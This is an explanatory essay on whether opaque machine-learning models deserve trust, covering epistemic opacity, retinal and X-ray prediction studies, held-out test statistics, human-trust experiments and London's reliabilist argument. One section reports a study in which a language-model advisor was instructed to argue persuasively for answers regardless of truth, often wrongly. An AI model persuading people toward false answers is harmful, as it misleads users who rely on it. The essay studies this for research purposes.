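# Trusting machine-learning models that people cannot inspect, and what it shows when a model beats humans on a test

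## Opaque models, tests against people, and what trust means

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules a programmer wrote. Hospitals, courts and laboratories use such models for judgements that people used to make alone, such as whether an X-ray shows signs of disease. For many of these models, nobody can say which features of the input lead to a given answer. People often use them anyway because the model scored higher than people did on a test. Philosophers and practitioners disagree about whether that is a good enough reason. Some think a model only needs to be reliable, whether or not anyone can see how it works. Supporters of this view, called computational reliabilism, judge reliability from tests, the history of a model's use and expert knowledge. Others want to understand how the model reaches its answers, or mainly trust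 the people and checks around it.

### How a network learns a pattern

Most of these models are neural networks, which are very long formulas. A network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, multiplies and adds them in many successive layers, and produces a number representing an answer, such as the probability that the photograph shows a woman's eye. The multipliers are called weights. They start out random, so the first answers are useless.

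Training changes the weights. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, describe the routine for a network that they built at Google to work on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The training program feeds in a photograph, compares the network's answer with the known label, and shifts the weights slightly in whichever direction makes the error on that photograph smaller. Then it takes the next photograph. If L is the error and w is one of the weights, each step replaces w by

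w − η · ∂L/∂w

where ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error grows as w grows, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After a great many steps the network gives mostly right answers on its training photographs and, if all goes well, on new ones too. At no point does anyone tell the program what to look for.

The Google network had 22 million weights, and anyone who has the file can print them all. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, grants that a neural network is fully transparent in this mathematical sense, since every weight is open to inspection and a computer can carry out the whole calculation. But the printout does not show how the weights relate to eyes. Each weight scales one intermediate sum, which the next layer mixes with many others, so a single weight generally does not stand for the width of a blood vessel or anything else a doctor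 could name. The network's method for getting from photograph to answer took shape during training, and no programmer chose it, so there is no author to ask about it.

Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, used a model that people can read for the same task of telling men's eyes from women's. They measured 42 named quantities in each photograph, including the angles of the main blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the colour of the tissue around it. A regression then gave each quantity a single weight. Regressions of this kind let the group report that women's optic discs tend to be more oval than men's, that their vessels run closer to the centre of sharp vision, and that the tissue around the disc is greener. An eye doctor can question these findings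 and check, for example, whether the colour difference comes from the camera.

### Epistemic opacity

A neural network that people cannot read is usually called epistemically opaque, a term that comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time when that person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". He called it essentially epistemically opaque when the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

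Opacity in the weaker sense depends on who is looking and when. A company that keeps its program secret makes it opaque to customers but not to its own engineers, and publishing the program would remove that difference. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, distinguish this opacity from the kind that comes from the complexity of a computation and affects all users equally. Disclosure does not reduce the second kind. Humphreys thought that most processes in computational science were essentially opaque because they involve more steps than any person or group could follow, and Duede applies Humphreys's notion to neural networks.

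Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never settles what a relevant element is. If the elements are a few large pieces of a simulation, a scientist may well know how each of them came out, and the simulation is then not opaque. Nobody can know all the single additions in a simulation, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

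The objection has some force for neural networks. A person could check any one multiplication in the Google network without learning why the output was "woman". A workable definition combines Humphreys's reference to a person with Beisbart's point about relevance: a process is epistemically opaque to someone who does not know all the steps that matter to whether its result is right. For a neural network, knowing those steps includes knowing which features of the input the answer depends on and why those features go with the right answer.

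### Patterns that people could not see

Three results from 2017 to 2021 showed that networks sometimes respond to patterns in the data that people do not perceive. This makes opacity matter more, because a doctor who could see the same patterns could check the network's answers against them and ignore the weights.

Predicting sex from retinal photographs is the simplest of the three cases. Poplin and colleagues trained their models on photographs from 284,335 patients. They reported the result as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model correctly ranks a randomly chosen man's photograph against a randomly chosen woman's. An AUC of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The models reached 0.97 both on 12,026 people from UK Biobank, a British research collection, and on 999 patients of an American eye-screening service. Eye doctors had not been trained to tell a patient's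 sex from the retina, since they had no use for that skill.

Poplin and colleagues compared their models with chance, not with people. In 2023, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tested 26 ophthalmologists for a human baseline in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. The ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than 31 people without any expertise. The group then tried to identify the pattern that their own network used. They looked at images that highlight the regions a network responds to, wrote down 14 guesses about how male and female retinas differ, and tested each guess on photographs not used in training. Nine guesses held up, and five of those held up again on another new set, including the guesses that men's retinas have longer vessels with more branches and a darker area around the optic disc. After brief training on these features, the ophthalmologists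 did much better.

So the pattern was not permanently beyond human sight, which shows why Humphreys's definition needs a date. It is harder to say how much of the pattern people have recovered. Yamashita and colleagues, writing in March 2026, still call the features behind the networks' predictions "elusive". Their own 42 measurements classify 80.4% of people over 40 correctly, which they compare with 97% for AI. But the 97% is Poplin's AUC of 0.97 restated as an accuracy, which is a different quantity. A better comparison is with the network in Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, which classified 86.5% of photographs correctly in internal testing and 78.6% of photographs from outside. The readable model is about six points behind the internal figure, rather than the nearly seventeen suggested by the restated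 AUC. Even six is a rough number, because the two groups photographed different populations. The original 0.97 is also the best result of its kind. A table in Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, lists AUCs from 0.60 upwards, with the highest for the two models that had by far the most training images.

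The finding that networks can predict race from X-rays caused more alarm. In *Reading Race* (2021), a preprint many readers know by Judy Gichoya's name from the 2022 journal version, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone. For Black patients, the AUC on chest X-rays was between 0.95 and 0.99, and it stayed between 0.96 and 0.98 when the team tested a network trained on one hospital collection on images from another. Hand X-rays gave 0.91 and mammograms 0.82 to 0.84. Chest CT scans gave 0.96 per patient within the original collection and 0.87 to 0.90 on outside collections.

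The team then tested whether the networks were relying on body weight or on diseases that are more common in one group. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.52 to 0.55, which is close to guessing, and the distribution of diseases did so with an AUC of 0.57 to 0.61. When the team removed the information about bone density from the X-rays, the networks still reached 0.94 to 0.96. They could also still predict race from blurred, cropped and noisy images.

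In a further experiment, the team took a network trained to find disease in chest X-rays, replaced its last layer, and trained only the new layer to predict race. It reached 0.86, so information about race was present in the rest of the network, which had not been trained to predict it. This explains the alarm, because the network could have used that information to detect disease, though the experiment does not prove that it did. Banerjee and colleagues point out that if a model misclassified every Black patient on that basis, radiologists looking at the same images would have no way to tell. Their statement that clinical experts cannot see race in these images is based on the absence of any known, reliable marker for it, which is weaker support than the test of 26 ophthalmologists gives for the corresponding claim about the retina.

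The last result, from Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, concerns everyday photographs. They studied adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but that a network gets wrong. They altered photographs so that a network mistook, for example, a dog for a cat, labelled the altered photographs with the network's mistaken answers, and trained a new network on them. The labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new network classified unaltered photographs well above chance. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that are associated with cats in ordinary photographs. According to Grote, Genin and Sullivan in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, the predominant interpretation of adversarial examples is that networks pick up features that are useful for prediction and that humans cannot perceive.

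### What a held-out test guarantees

People who can neither read a model nor see what it responds to can still count how often it is right, but they must use cases that the model did not train on. A network with millions of weights can fit almost anything. In an extreme example from Grote and colleagues, a deep network trained on white noise fits its training sample very well and then fails on all new data. For simpler models, researchers can use statistical learning theory to work out how far to trust a training score, given the size of the sample and the richness of the set of formulas that the training searched. Deep learning commonly searches sets so rich that the theory gives no useful answer. Nearly all the evidence of a model's accuracy then comes from the held-out test, which measures accuracy on examples that the developers kept out of training.

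It can carry a good deal. Suppose that a model's true accuracy, over all the cases that some source would ever supply, is p. The developers draw n cases from that source at random and find that the model gets a share p̂ of them right. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the two differ by e or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ e) ≤ 2exp(−2ne²)

For 95% confidence, setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives e = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 1,000 test cases, e is 0.043, so the test measures the model's accuracy to within about 4.3 percentage points. The margin is about 1.4 points with 10,000 cases and nearly 14 with 100. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases.

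Hoeffding's bound does not depend on what is inside the model, so the margin is the same for a network of 22 million weights as for a simple rule. This is the strongest reason to think that opacity need not prevent people from relying on a model. Because the bound is so general, its margin is somewhat wide. Delavari and colleagues (2025) tested a network on 448 retinal images and found an accuracy of 69.2%. Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of 6.4 points either way. By resampling the test results, they estimated a range of 65.0% to 73.7%, or a little over four points either way.

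The bound holds only under conditions that testers easily break. The model must be fixed before the test. If developers look at the test results, adjust the model and test again on the same cases, they are in effect choosing the model by its test score, and the score will overstate how well it performs. Grote and colleagues take the strict view that a test set is good for only one use. The cases must also be independent of one another. Poplin's British test group supplied 24,008 images from 12,026 people, and two photographs of the same person are not independent. Even a properly run test can mislead by chance. The 95% describes the procedure as a whole, so up to one such test in twenty may miss by more than the margin, and testers can't tell from the score which ones do.

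Above all, future cases must come from the same source as the test cases. Grote and colleagues state that the theory gives no guarantee otherwise. The drop in Korot's results from 86.5% to 78.6% shows what a change of source, or distribution shift, can look like. More test cases from the old source would have made the 86.5% estimate more precise, but they would not have predicted the drop.

Even when the source of the cases doesn't change, the guarantee covers only the average over all cases, not which cases the model gets wrong. In CheXpert, one of the chest X-ray collections that Banerjee and colleagues used, 6% of the patients are Black. A model that was wrong about every Black patient and right about everyone else would be right about 94% of patients, and a large held-out test would confirm that figure very precisely.

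### Trust, reliance and the usual argument

People rely on a model when they act on its output, and they trust it when they are willing to depend on it without checking each result. The two often go together, but either can occur without the other. A nurse who does not trust a warning system may still follow it because hospital policy requires it. A radiologist may trust a program but not rely on it because her clinic has not bought it. Some philosophers reserve the word "trust" for people, arguing that a person can betray someone whereas a machine can only fail, so a model can deserve reliance at most.

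Whether a model's opacity matters depends largely on how far people rely on the model. Duede describes mathematicians who suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property from the geometric ones, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This persuaded them that the link existed, and further analysis of the network pointed to the three geometric quantities that mattered most. But they used these results only to form a conjecture, which then needed a proof. If the network had been wrong, they would have lost some time. Nobody had to trust it, so its opacity did no harm. A clinic that treats patients according to a network's output does have to trust the network, because it has no proof to check the output against.

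Doboszewski and Elder think that the same holds well beyond mathematics. People came to trust microscopes and other instruments without understanding how they worked, and a model's performance can also show that it is reliable, provided that other methods independently check its results. Astronomers can often apply several methods to the same data. But an independent check may be hard to find when a model does something that people cannot do at all, which is when a model is most attractive.

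When people propose to let a model take over a task from human experts, the reasoning behind the proposal usually comes to something like this:

1. The model outscored people on a test.
2. The test measures the task, and the comparison with people was fair.
3. Use will resemble the test, and the model's errors will cost no more than people's errors do.
4. People will notice the remaining failures in time.

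Therefore, one should rely on the model rather than on people.

In practice, people often state only the test result and the conclusion, and leave out the steps between them. If all four premises are true, the argument is reasonable, and a hospital that rejected it would be choosing worse care for its patients. The statistics of the held-out test are mainly relevant to the claim that the model outscored people, and even that claim needs some caution. A lead of three points on 1,000 cases is smaller than Hoeffding's margin on the model's score alone, although comparing results case by case on the same test can sometimes establish a smaller difference.

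The other premises need other kinds of evidence. A model can score well by using a shortcut, a pattern that gives right answers on the test without requiring the task that the test is meant to measure. Its score is then weak evidence that it can do the task. The harm from errors also has to be measured separately, because accuracy counts all errors equally. Suppose that doctors reading 1,000 scans miss 10 cancers and raise 70 false alarms, while a model misses 30 and raises 20. The model is more accurate, with 50 errors to the doctors' 80. But if a missed cancer is as bad as ten false alarms, the doctors' errors are as bad as 170 false alarms and the model's are as bad as 320.

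Anyone can check whether an opaque model outscored people by counting right answers, but its opacity makes the rest of the argument for trusting it hard to check. If a readable rule sends every patient with a temperature above 38 degrees for a blood test, a nurse can tell in advance that it will miss a patient who has just taken something for a fever. She can also say whether the rule suits a new ward, and she knows which patients to watch. Nobody can do this for a neural network by reading its weights. To learn whether the network was doing the task, whether the pattern it found will hold in a new hospital, or which patients it will fail, people have to run more tests or wait for errors to come to light.

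The claim that people will notice failures in time is also hard to reconcile with trust. Someone who trusts a model, in the sense of depending on it without checking each result, has given up the most direct way of noticing its errors. Those errors then have to be found in other ways, such as through regular audits, a second method, or the later course of the illness. Even a radiologist who checked every image might find nothing wrong if the model used a pattern that people cannot perceive, as with race in a chest X-ray.

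## What leads people to trust a model they cannot inspect

Someone deciding whether to follow an opaque model usually has two kinds of evidence, its accuracy on a held-out test and whatever they have since seen of its results. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three randomized experiments that separated the effects of the two. The participants were American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They read about someone who had been to a real speed-dating event, including how that person rated their date, and predicted whether the person wanted to see the date again. Then they saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Everyone did this 40 times, and after the first 20 a screen showed them their own accuracy and the model's.

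### Stated and observed accuracy

The first experiment had 1,994 participants. The researchers told some of them nothing about the model's accuracy, and told the others that it had been right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of earlier cases. All participants then saw the same 40 predictions, so differences between the groups came from the stated accuracy rather than the quality of the advice. The main measure of trust was the switch fraction, the share of cases in which participants adopted the model's prediction after their own first prediction had differed from it.

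People switched more often when the stated accuracy was 90% or 95% than when it was 60%, 70% or not given. The effect was modest. In the first half, the stated figure accounted for about 6% of the variation among participants in how often they switched. After all participants had learned that the model was right on 80% of the first 20 cases, the stated figure accounted for 1.4%. A bonus of ten cents for each right answer made no detectable difference.

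In the second experiment, with 757 participants, the researchers stated an accuracy of 60% or 90% and chose the cases so that the model got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 right. The stated accuracy still affected people who had seen the model get all 20 right, but had no detectable effect on those who had seen it get 55% right. The third experiment, with 1,042 participants, compared observed accuracies of 55%, 80% and 100%. People followed the model more when it had done better, whether the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. In this experiment, the stated accuracy had some effect even on people who had seen the model do poorly, perhaps because 50% and 90% are further apart than 60% and 90%.

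So people gave a lot of weight to 20 cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, 20 randomly drawn cases measure a model's accuracy only to within about 30 percentage points, while the 500 held-out cases behind the stated figures in the first experiment measure it to within about 6. A model that is right 80% of the time will score 70% or less on its first 20 cases about one time in five, and some users will then drop it for no good reason. But the larger test is a good guide only if the new cases resemble the old ones. Yin and colleagues point out that when they don't, people should probably pay attention to their own experience.

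Opacity alone does not seem to deter people much. Yin and colleagues cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, who found no evidence that people were more willing to follow a transparent model than a black box. They also cite a study in which Ryan Kennedy and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of algorithms for predicting whether offenders would reoffend. People mostly based their choices on the amount of training data, who had made the algorithm and its stated accuracy, and less often on how transparent it was.

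### Confidence scores and explained percentages

An accuracy figure is an average, so users cannot tell from it which predictions to doubt. Many models therefore attach a confidence score to each prediction, an estimate of the probability that the prediction is right. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) added such scores to the speed-dating task, with 1,224 participants. Some participants saw scores between 0.5 and 0.8 throughout, and others saw scores between 0.8 and 1. The researchers also varied the stated accuracy (60% or 90%) and the accuracy that participants observed in the first half (55% or 95%).

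Among participants whose model went on to score 55%, high confidence scores raised the average belief that a prediction was right by 7.2 percentage points but had no effect on self-reported trust. A stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised belief by only 2.7 points but raised self-reported trust by 7.7%. Rechkemmer and Yin conclude that accuracy figures influence people's willingness to follow a model more than confidence scores do, but the evidence on behaviour before feedback is weaker than that suggests. In this group, confidence raised switching to the model's prediction by 0.15 standard deviations and stated accuracy raised it by 0.17. The main difference is that the margin of error for confidence just includes zero. The contrast between confidence and stated accuracy was clearer among participants with the better model, where confidence had no effect on switching. After feedback,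 observed accuracy had a larger effect than confidence on everything except belief in the predictions.

People can reasonably pay little attention to a model's confidence scores, because the scores may be poor guides to whether its predictions are right. On the 40 cases in this experiment, the correlation between a prediction's score and whether it was right was 0.64 for the neural network but 0.18 for one of the other models. Participants never learned which individual predictions were right, so they could hardly tell a useful score from a nearly useless one.

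People might also follow good models too rarely because they do not understand what an accuracy percentage means in practice. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, tested this with 281 participants who approved or rejected ten loan applications, first alone and then with a system's advice. One group saw only the advice. Another also learned that the system was 75% accurate, and a third learned this and read that it was about as reliable as, for example, a five-day weather forecast or the punctuality of French trains. In a second study, another 248 people each saw several such comparisons.

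The comparisons could make the figure easier to understand, and when they did, people reported slightly more trust. But people did not rely on the system any better. In a pilot study, 20 people who judged the same ten applications without help got only 43% right, so advice could have helped. Participants in the main study kept their first decision about 78% of the time after seeing the system's advice. From this, He and colleagues infer that people overestimated their own skill, but they did not measure this directly and leave it as a question for further work.

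### Seeing the model do better

The speed-dating experiments give some support to that inference, because participants in them did learn how well they had performed. In all ten groups of the first experiment, participants agreed with the model more often after the feedback screen than before it. Even those who had expected 95% accuracy and found 80% did so, which means disappointment with the model cannot have been the main influence. Nearly everyone had just learned that the model was better than they were, since only 68 of the 1,994 participants had matched it.

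Yin and colleagues then looked at people whose own score lay between the model's stated and observed accuracy, such as someone who read that the model was 60% accurate, scored 70%, and saw the model score 80%. These people tended to follow the model more after the feedback, which fits the idea that they compared their own score with its observed score. Comparing themselves with the stated figure should have made them trust it less. The one exception was a model with a stated accuracy of 90% that was right only 55% of the time. Even people who scored below 55% did not clearly follow it more.

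The researchers did this analysis after the fact, and every participant saw the feedback screen. Without a group that continued without feedback, it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from the comparison and how much from getting used to the task. Still, the researchers suggest applying the finding by having people make their own predictions first and then showing them how they did.

None of these experiments told one group of participants that the model outperformed people or experts and withheld that information from another group, so they do not show how much the claim itself raises reliance. When participants were told the model's accuracy, they were not given a human figure to compare it with. A score of 90% would be a reason to follow a model if people score 60% on the same task, but a reason to ignore it if they score 98%. The feedback screen came closest to testing the claim,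 because it let participants compare the model's results with their own on cases they had just worked through. A patient who hears that a program outscored a group of radiologists has no such experience to compare the claim with, and these results do not show whether it would influence that patient more or less than the feedback influenced participants.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

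Other experiments seem to contradict the finding that people follow a model that does better than they do. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people stop trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it predicts better than humans. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported what looks like the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. For instance, people trusted a prediction about a song's popularity or a romantic match more when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a human expert.

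Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes, while Logg's knew where the advice came from but had seen no record of mistakes. Trust also depends on the alternative. In Logg's experiments, people preferred the algorithm less strongly when the alternative was their own prediction rather than an expert's. The subject matters too. Michael Yeomans and colleagues found that people preferred human recommendations of jokes, even though the algorithm better predicted which ones someone would find funny. Dietvorst's group later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its predictions slightly.

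Seeing errors does not always produce aversion, however. In Yin's first experiment, everyone learned that the model had been wrong four times out of 20, and people followed it more afterwards. This is probably because they saw only the model's total beside their own, usually worse, total, and never found out which predictions were wrong. Someone who watches an algorithm make a particular mistake may think they would have avoided it, but that is much harder to believe when they see only an overall score. Similarly, Yin and colleagues cite a study of automated systems in which failures affected users' trust more strongly than successes did.

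If this is right, the same person can show appreciation first and aversion later, starting out willing to take a machine's advice and becoming less willing once its errors are plain. How people respond to errors that nobody points out is a separate question, and an important one for opaque models.

### Advice that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied trust through conversations in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with an advisor by text message. The advisor was a large language model, a neural network that produces text. The researchers instructed it to argue as persuasively as it could for one of the two answers, whether or not that answer was true. Participants knew only that the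 advisor might not always be correct. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer all four times with some participants, twice with others and never with the rest. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer.

Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment (123 students) but not in the second (128 students). In both, the fifth question was one that the participant had been unsure about. In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the advisor argued for the wrong answer.

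| Fifth question | Correct answers shown? | Advisor always right before | Advisor right half the time | Advisor always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant sure and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Participant sure and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

*Share of participants who accepted the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation, from Jones and colleagues.*

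When participants saw the correct answers, they relied much less on an advisor with a bad record. When they didn't see the answers, the record made no reliable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% in the last row could be due to chance. The 61% in the first row overstates the advisor's influence, because these participants were so unsure of their first answers that the researchers expected about 40% to switch by chance. Such uncertainty doesn't explain the 48%, because those participants had put their confidence at 95% on average. They had also been right, and had already heard four wrong answers from the same advisor.

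Participants could partly tell good advice from bad. In the third experiment's early conversations without feedback, participants who disagreed with the advisor came round to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. They resisted many of the false arguments, but trusted the advisor just as much on the next question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor is unreliable. Even with feedback, people did not always act on their judgment of the advisor. In the first experiment, 61% of the participants with the always-wrong advisor took its advice in the last conversation, although the group as a whole rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 afterwards.

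Half of the 420 students in the third experiment received only a line stating which answer was correct, without reasons, which is closer to a model's bare label than a chatbot's argument is. These lines persuaded far fewer people than the arguments did, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25% accepted the final hint from a source that had always been right and 6% from one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

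A fourth experiment, with 386 adults recruited online, compared a newer language model with human advisors. Across all conversations, the model's answer prevailed 83% of the time and the human advisors' answers 65%. The difference appeared in the first conversation, before either had a record, which supports the view that trust in these systems starts high and falls with visible errors. But it is weak evidence that people prefer advice because it comes from a machine. Nobody told the participants which kind of advisor they had, though most of those who talked to the model guessed correctly. The model's messages were also about four times as long as the humans' and used mathematics far more often, so participants may have followed its advice because its arguments were better.

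All of these findings come from short sessions in which participants earned nothing for being right and the advisor was instructed to persuade them. Few assistants outside the laboratory are wrong four times in a row on questions like these. People could respond quite differently to a system that is occasionally wrong over months of use.

### Trust and looking at the evidence

Participants in those conversations could check the advice only against their own knowledge. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) also gave people documents to check. They showed 208 online workers eight factual claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Each claim came with a language model's verdict of true or false, a certainty percentage and the two documents the verdict was based on, which participants could click to open. Some participants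 also saw a written explanation. Half of the verdicts were wrong, and participants had to decide whether to use each one or do more research.

People told good advice from bad fairly well, following 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones, and 64% of them opened the documents for every claim. Those who reported more trust in the system at the end were more likely to have followed its advice (r = .425) and less likely to have based their decisions on the evidence (r = −.29). Differences in trust account for about 18% of the variation in following advice and about 8% of the variation in relying on evidence.

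The first of these figures conflicts with others that Warren and colleagues report. Within each of the three groups that saw different explanations, the correlation between trust and following the advice is negative (−.35, −.17 and −.35). The groups followed the advice at similar rates and did not differ detectably in trust, so three negative correlations could not combine into a clearly positive one. One set of signs is probably a mistake. A positive correlation makes more sense and fits what participants wrote, but the number needs checking before anyone relies on it.

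The correlations also don't show that trust made people neglect the evidence, because participants rated their trust after they had judged all eight claims. Someone who distrusted the system from the start may have read the documents for that reason. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". But someone who read the documents carefully would also have found that half the verdicts were wrong and trusted the system less as a result, as another participant described. To tell which came first, researchers would have to vary people's trust at the outset and then see who opens the documents.

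### Reliance and justified trust

Measures such as the switch fraction record how often people follow a model, not whether they should. In Yin's first experiment, participants told that the model was 95% accurate received the same advice as those told it was 60% accurate. Those who saw the higher figure were more likely to follow the advice and usually gained by doing so, since the model was right on 80% of the first 20 cases and almost all participants did worse. They would have gained very little by following the model that was right only 55% of the time. With both models, a high stated accuracy made people rely on the model more before they had seen its results.

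*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to distinguish appropriate reliance from trust. Raees and Papangelis favour a definition in which people rely on a system appropriately when they can tell its correct advice from its incorrect advice and act accordingly. A study by He and colleagues measured this in two ways. The first was how often people switched to the system's answer when they were wrong at first and the system was right. The second was how often they kept their own answer when they were right at first and the system was wrong. Someone who always follows the system scores 100% on the first measure and zero on the second. Raees and Papangelis regard such a person as merely complying, even if the system is accurate enough that the results are good.

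This standard works for fact-checking with the documents at hand, but it is harder to apply to a model that finds patterns people cannot see. Suppose that a model is right in 80% of cases and a doctor in 60%, and that the doctor cannot tell which of the model's answers are wrong. If she always follows the model, she is right 80% of the time. If she follows it in four out of five cases, chosen at random, and uses her own judgement in the rest, she is right 76% of the time (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 60). Using her own judgement lowers her accuracy, so she does best to always follow the model. Whether she is also justified in doing so depends on whether the 80% figure is correct and still holds for her patients, which she cannot learn from individual cases.

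She could learn it from outcomes, as the participants who saw the correct answers did. But a biopsy result may take weeks, a missed tumour may be discovered years later in another hospital, and nobody will ever check some of the model's answers. Jones and colleagues think the prompt, clear feedback they provided is probably the exception in real use. Without it, the students in their experiments relied about equally on a source that had always been right and one that had always been wrong.

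## The view that a tested record is enough

A doctor who follows a model because it is right more often than she is may not know why any particular answer is right. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors have long relied on treatments and judgements that nobody could explain, and that careful testing justifies this better than an explanation would. He thinks a hospital can likewise rely on an opaque model that has been carefully tested.

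### Medicine without explanations

London starts from the expectation that experts should be able to explain their advice, which fits fields like structural engineering. Engineers know most of the causes that matter to a bridge, so an engineer planning one can use the properties of the site and materials to calculate how a design will behave under load, and can justify each choice to laypeople. Medical knowledge is much patchier. Doctors gave aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. When London wrote, they had used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and still weren't sure why it worked. In both cases, they had seen patients get better. London traces the point to Aristotle, who observed that people with experience and no theory often get better results than people who know only the theory.

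Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until a series of clinical trials showed that this was false. Doctors relied on a theory about how drugs act when they gave women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant, which also turned out to be a mistake. People at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in a trial developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than those who did not, and the researchers stopped the trial early. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although researchers usually have a theory of why each one should work.

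Clinicians' own judgement is often opaque too. Patients in a clinic differ from patients in trials, so a doctor adjusts a treatment for age, other illnesses and other factors. It may be unclear what information she used, or whether an equally qualified colleague would have decided the same way. London compares her judgement to a neural network in her head that other people cannot read. With a computer model, researchers can at least readily measure its accuracy and improve it step by step.

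London concludes that insisting on models people can follow can harm patients. If a network finds 92 of every 100 cancers, and a readable rule with the same number of false alarms finds 88, a hospital that chooses the rule because it is readable will miss four more cancers in every hundred. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" when no other benefit to patients makes up for such losses. This criticism applies only where the readable model is less accurate.

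Medical history strongly supports part of this view. Aspirin shows that a treatment can deserve trust before anyone can explain it, and radical mastectomy shows that a convincing explanation can be wrong. But the comparison between drugs and models is weaker in one respect, because lithium is the same substance in every hospital, while a network's accuracy can depend on the scanner, how staff take the images and the mix of patients. One good trial of a drug is therefore a better guide to how it will perform in the next hospital than one good test of a network is.

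### The conditions London attaches

London thinks a model needs more than a high score on one test. Just as regulators approve drugs for stated uses, he wants each model to have a list of the tasks for which researchers have confirmed its accuracy, and he wants hospitals to be discouraged from using it for anything else. Developers should test the model on several sets of data that reflect the variety of real settings, and look for the conditions under which its accuracy breaks down. Before the model enters routine care, researchers should compare it with standard care in prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time and measure outcomes that matter to them. After that, someone should keep auditing it, because medical practice changes.

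Limiting a model to stated tasks also matters because a model that predicts well may still give no guidance on what to do. One model for predicting which patients would return to hospital linked a negative cocaine test with a higher risk of return, but nobody could lower the risk by changing the test result. London makes a similar argument about the much-discussed model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Its predictions could be correct for patients who receive the usual intensive care and still be useless for deciding who needs that care. He suspects that readable models encourage this mistake, because people who can see an association are tempted to treat it as a cause.

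These conditions supply much of the support missing from the inference that a model is reliable because it outscored doctors. Trials and varied data help show whether conditions in use will resemble those of the test, and audits can help people notice failures. A model that has only beaten people on a benchmark does not meet London's standard.

### From reliable processes to reliable algorithms

London's argument is mainly about medicine, but the general theory behind it is process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains, Goldman held that whether a belief is justified depends on how the person came to have it. Beliefs from perception, memory and good reasoning are justified because these processes mostly produce true beliefs, while wishful thinking and guesswork often produce false ones. Well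 over half of the beliefs a process produces must be true, though not necessarily all of them. Goldman left the threshold vague because he thought justification was itself a vague idea.

Goldman's theory does not require a person to know that the process is reliable. Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 with the story of Norman, who is perfectly clairvoyant but has no evidence for or against having this power. One day Norman comes to believe, through clairvoyance, that the President is in New York. The belief comes from a reliable process, yet it seems wrong to call it justified. Goldman later replied that people judge a belief by whether its source is on their mental list of reliable processes, and that clairvoyance resembles things they have learned to distrust. This explains why people react to Norman as they do, but it may not show that the reaction is correct.

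A doctor who follows an excellent program that nobody has tested is much like Norman. The simplest form of process reliabilism implies that her beliefs are justified, so on that theory a tested record isn't even necessary. Anyone defending her reliance on the program to a patient or a court needs more than that theory.

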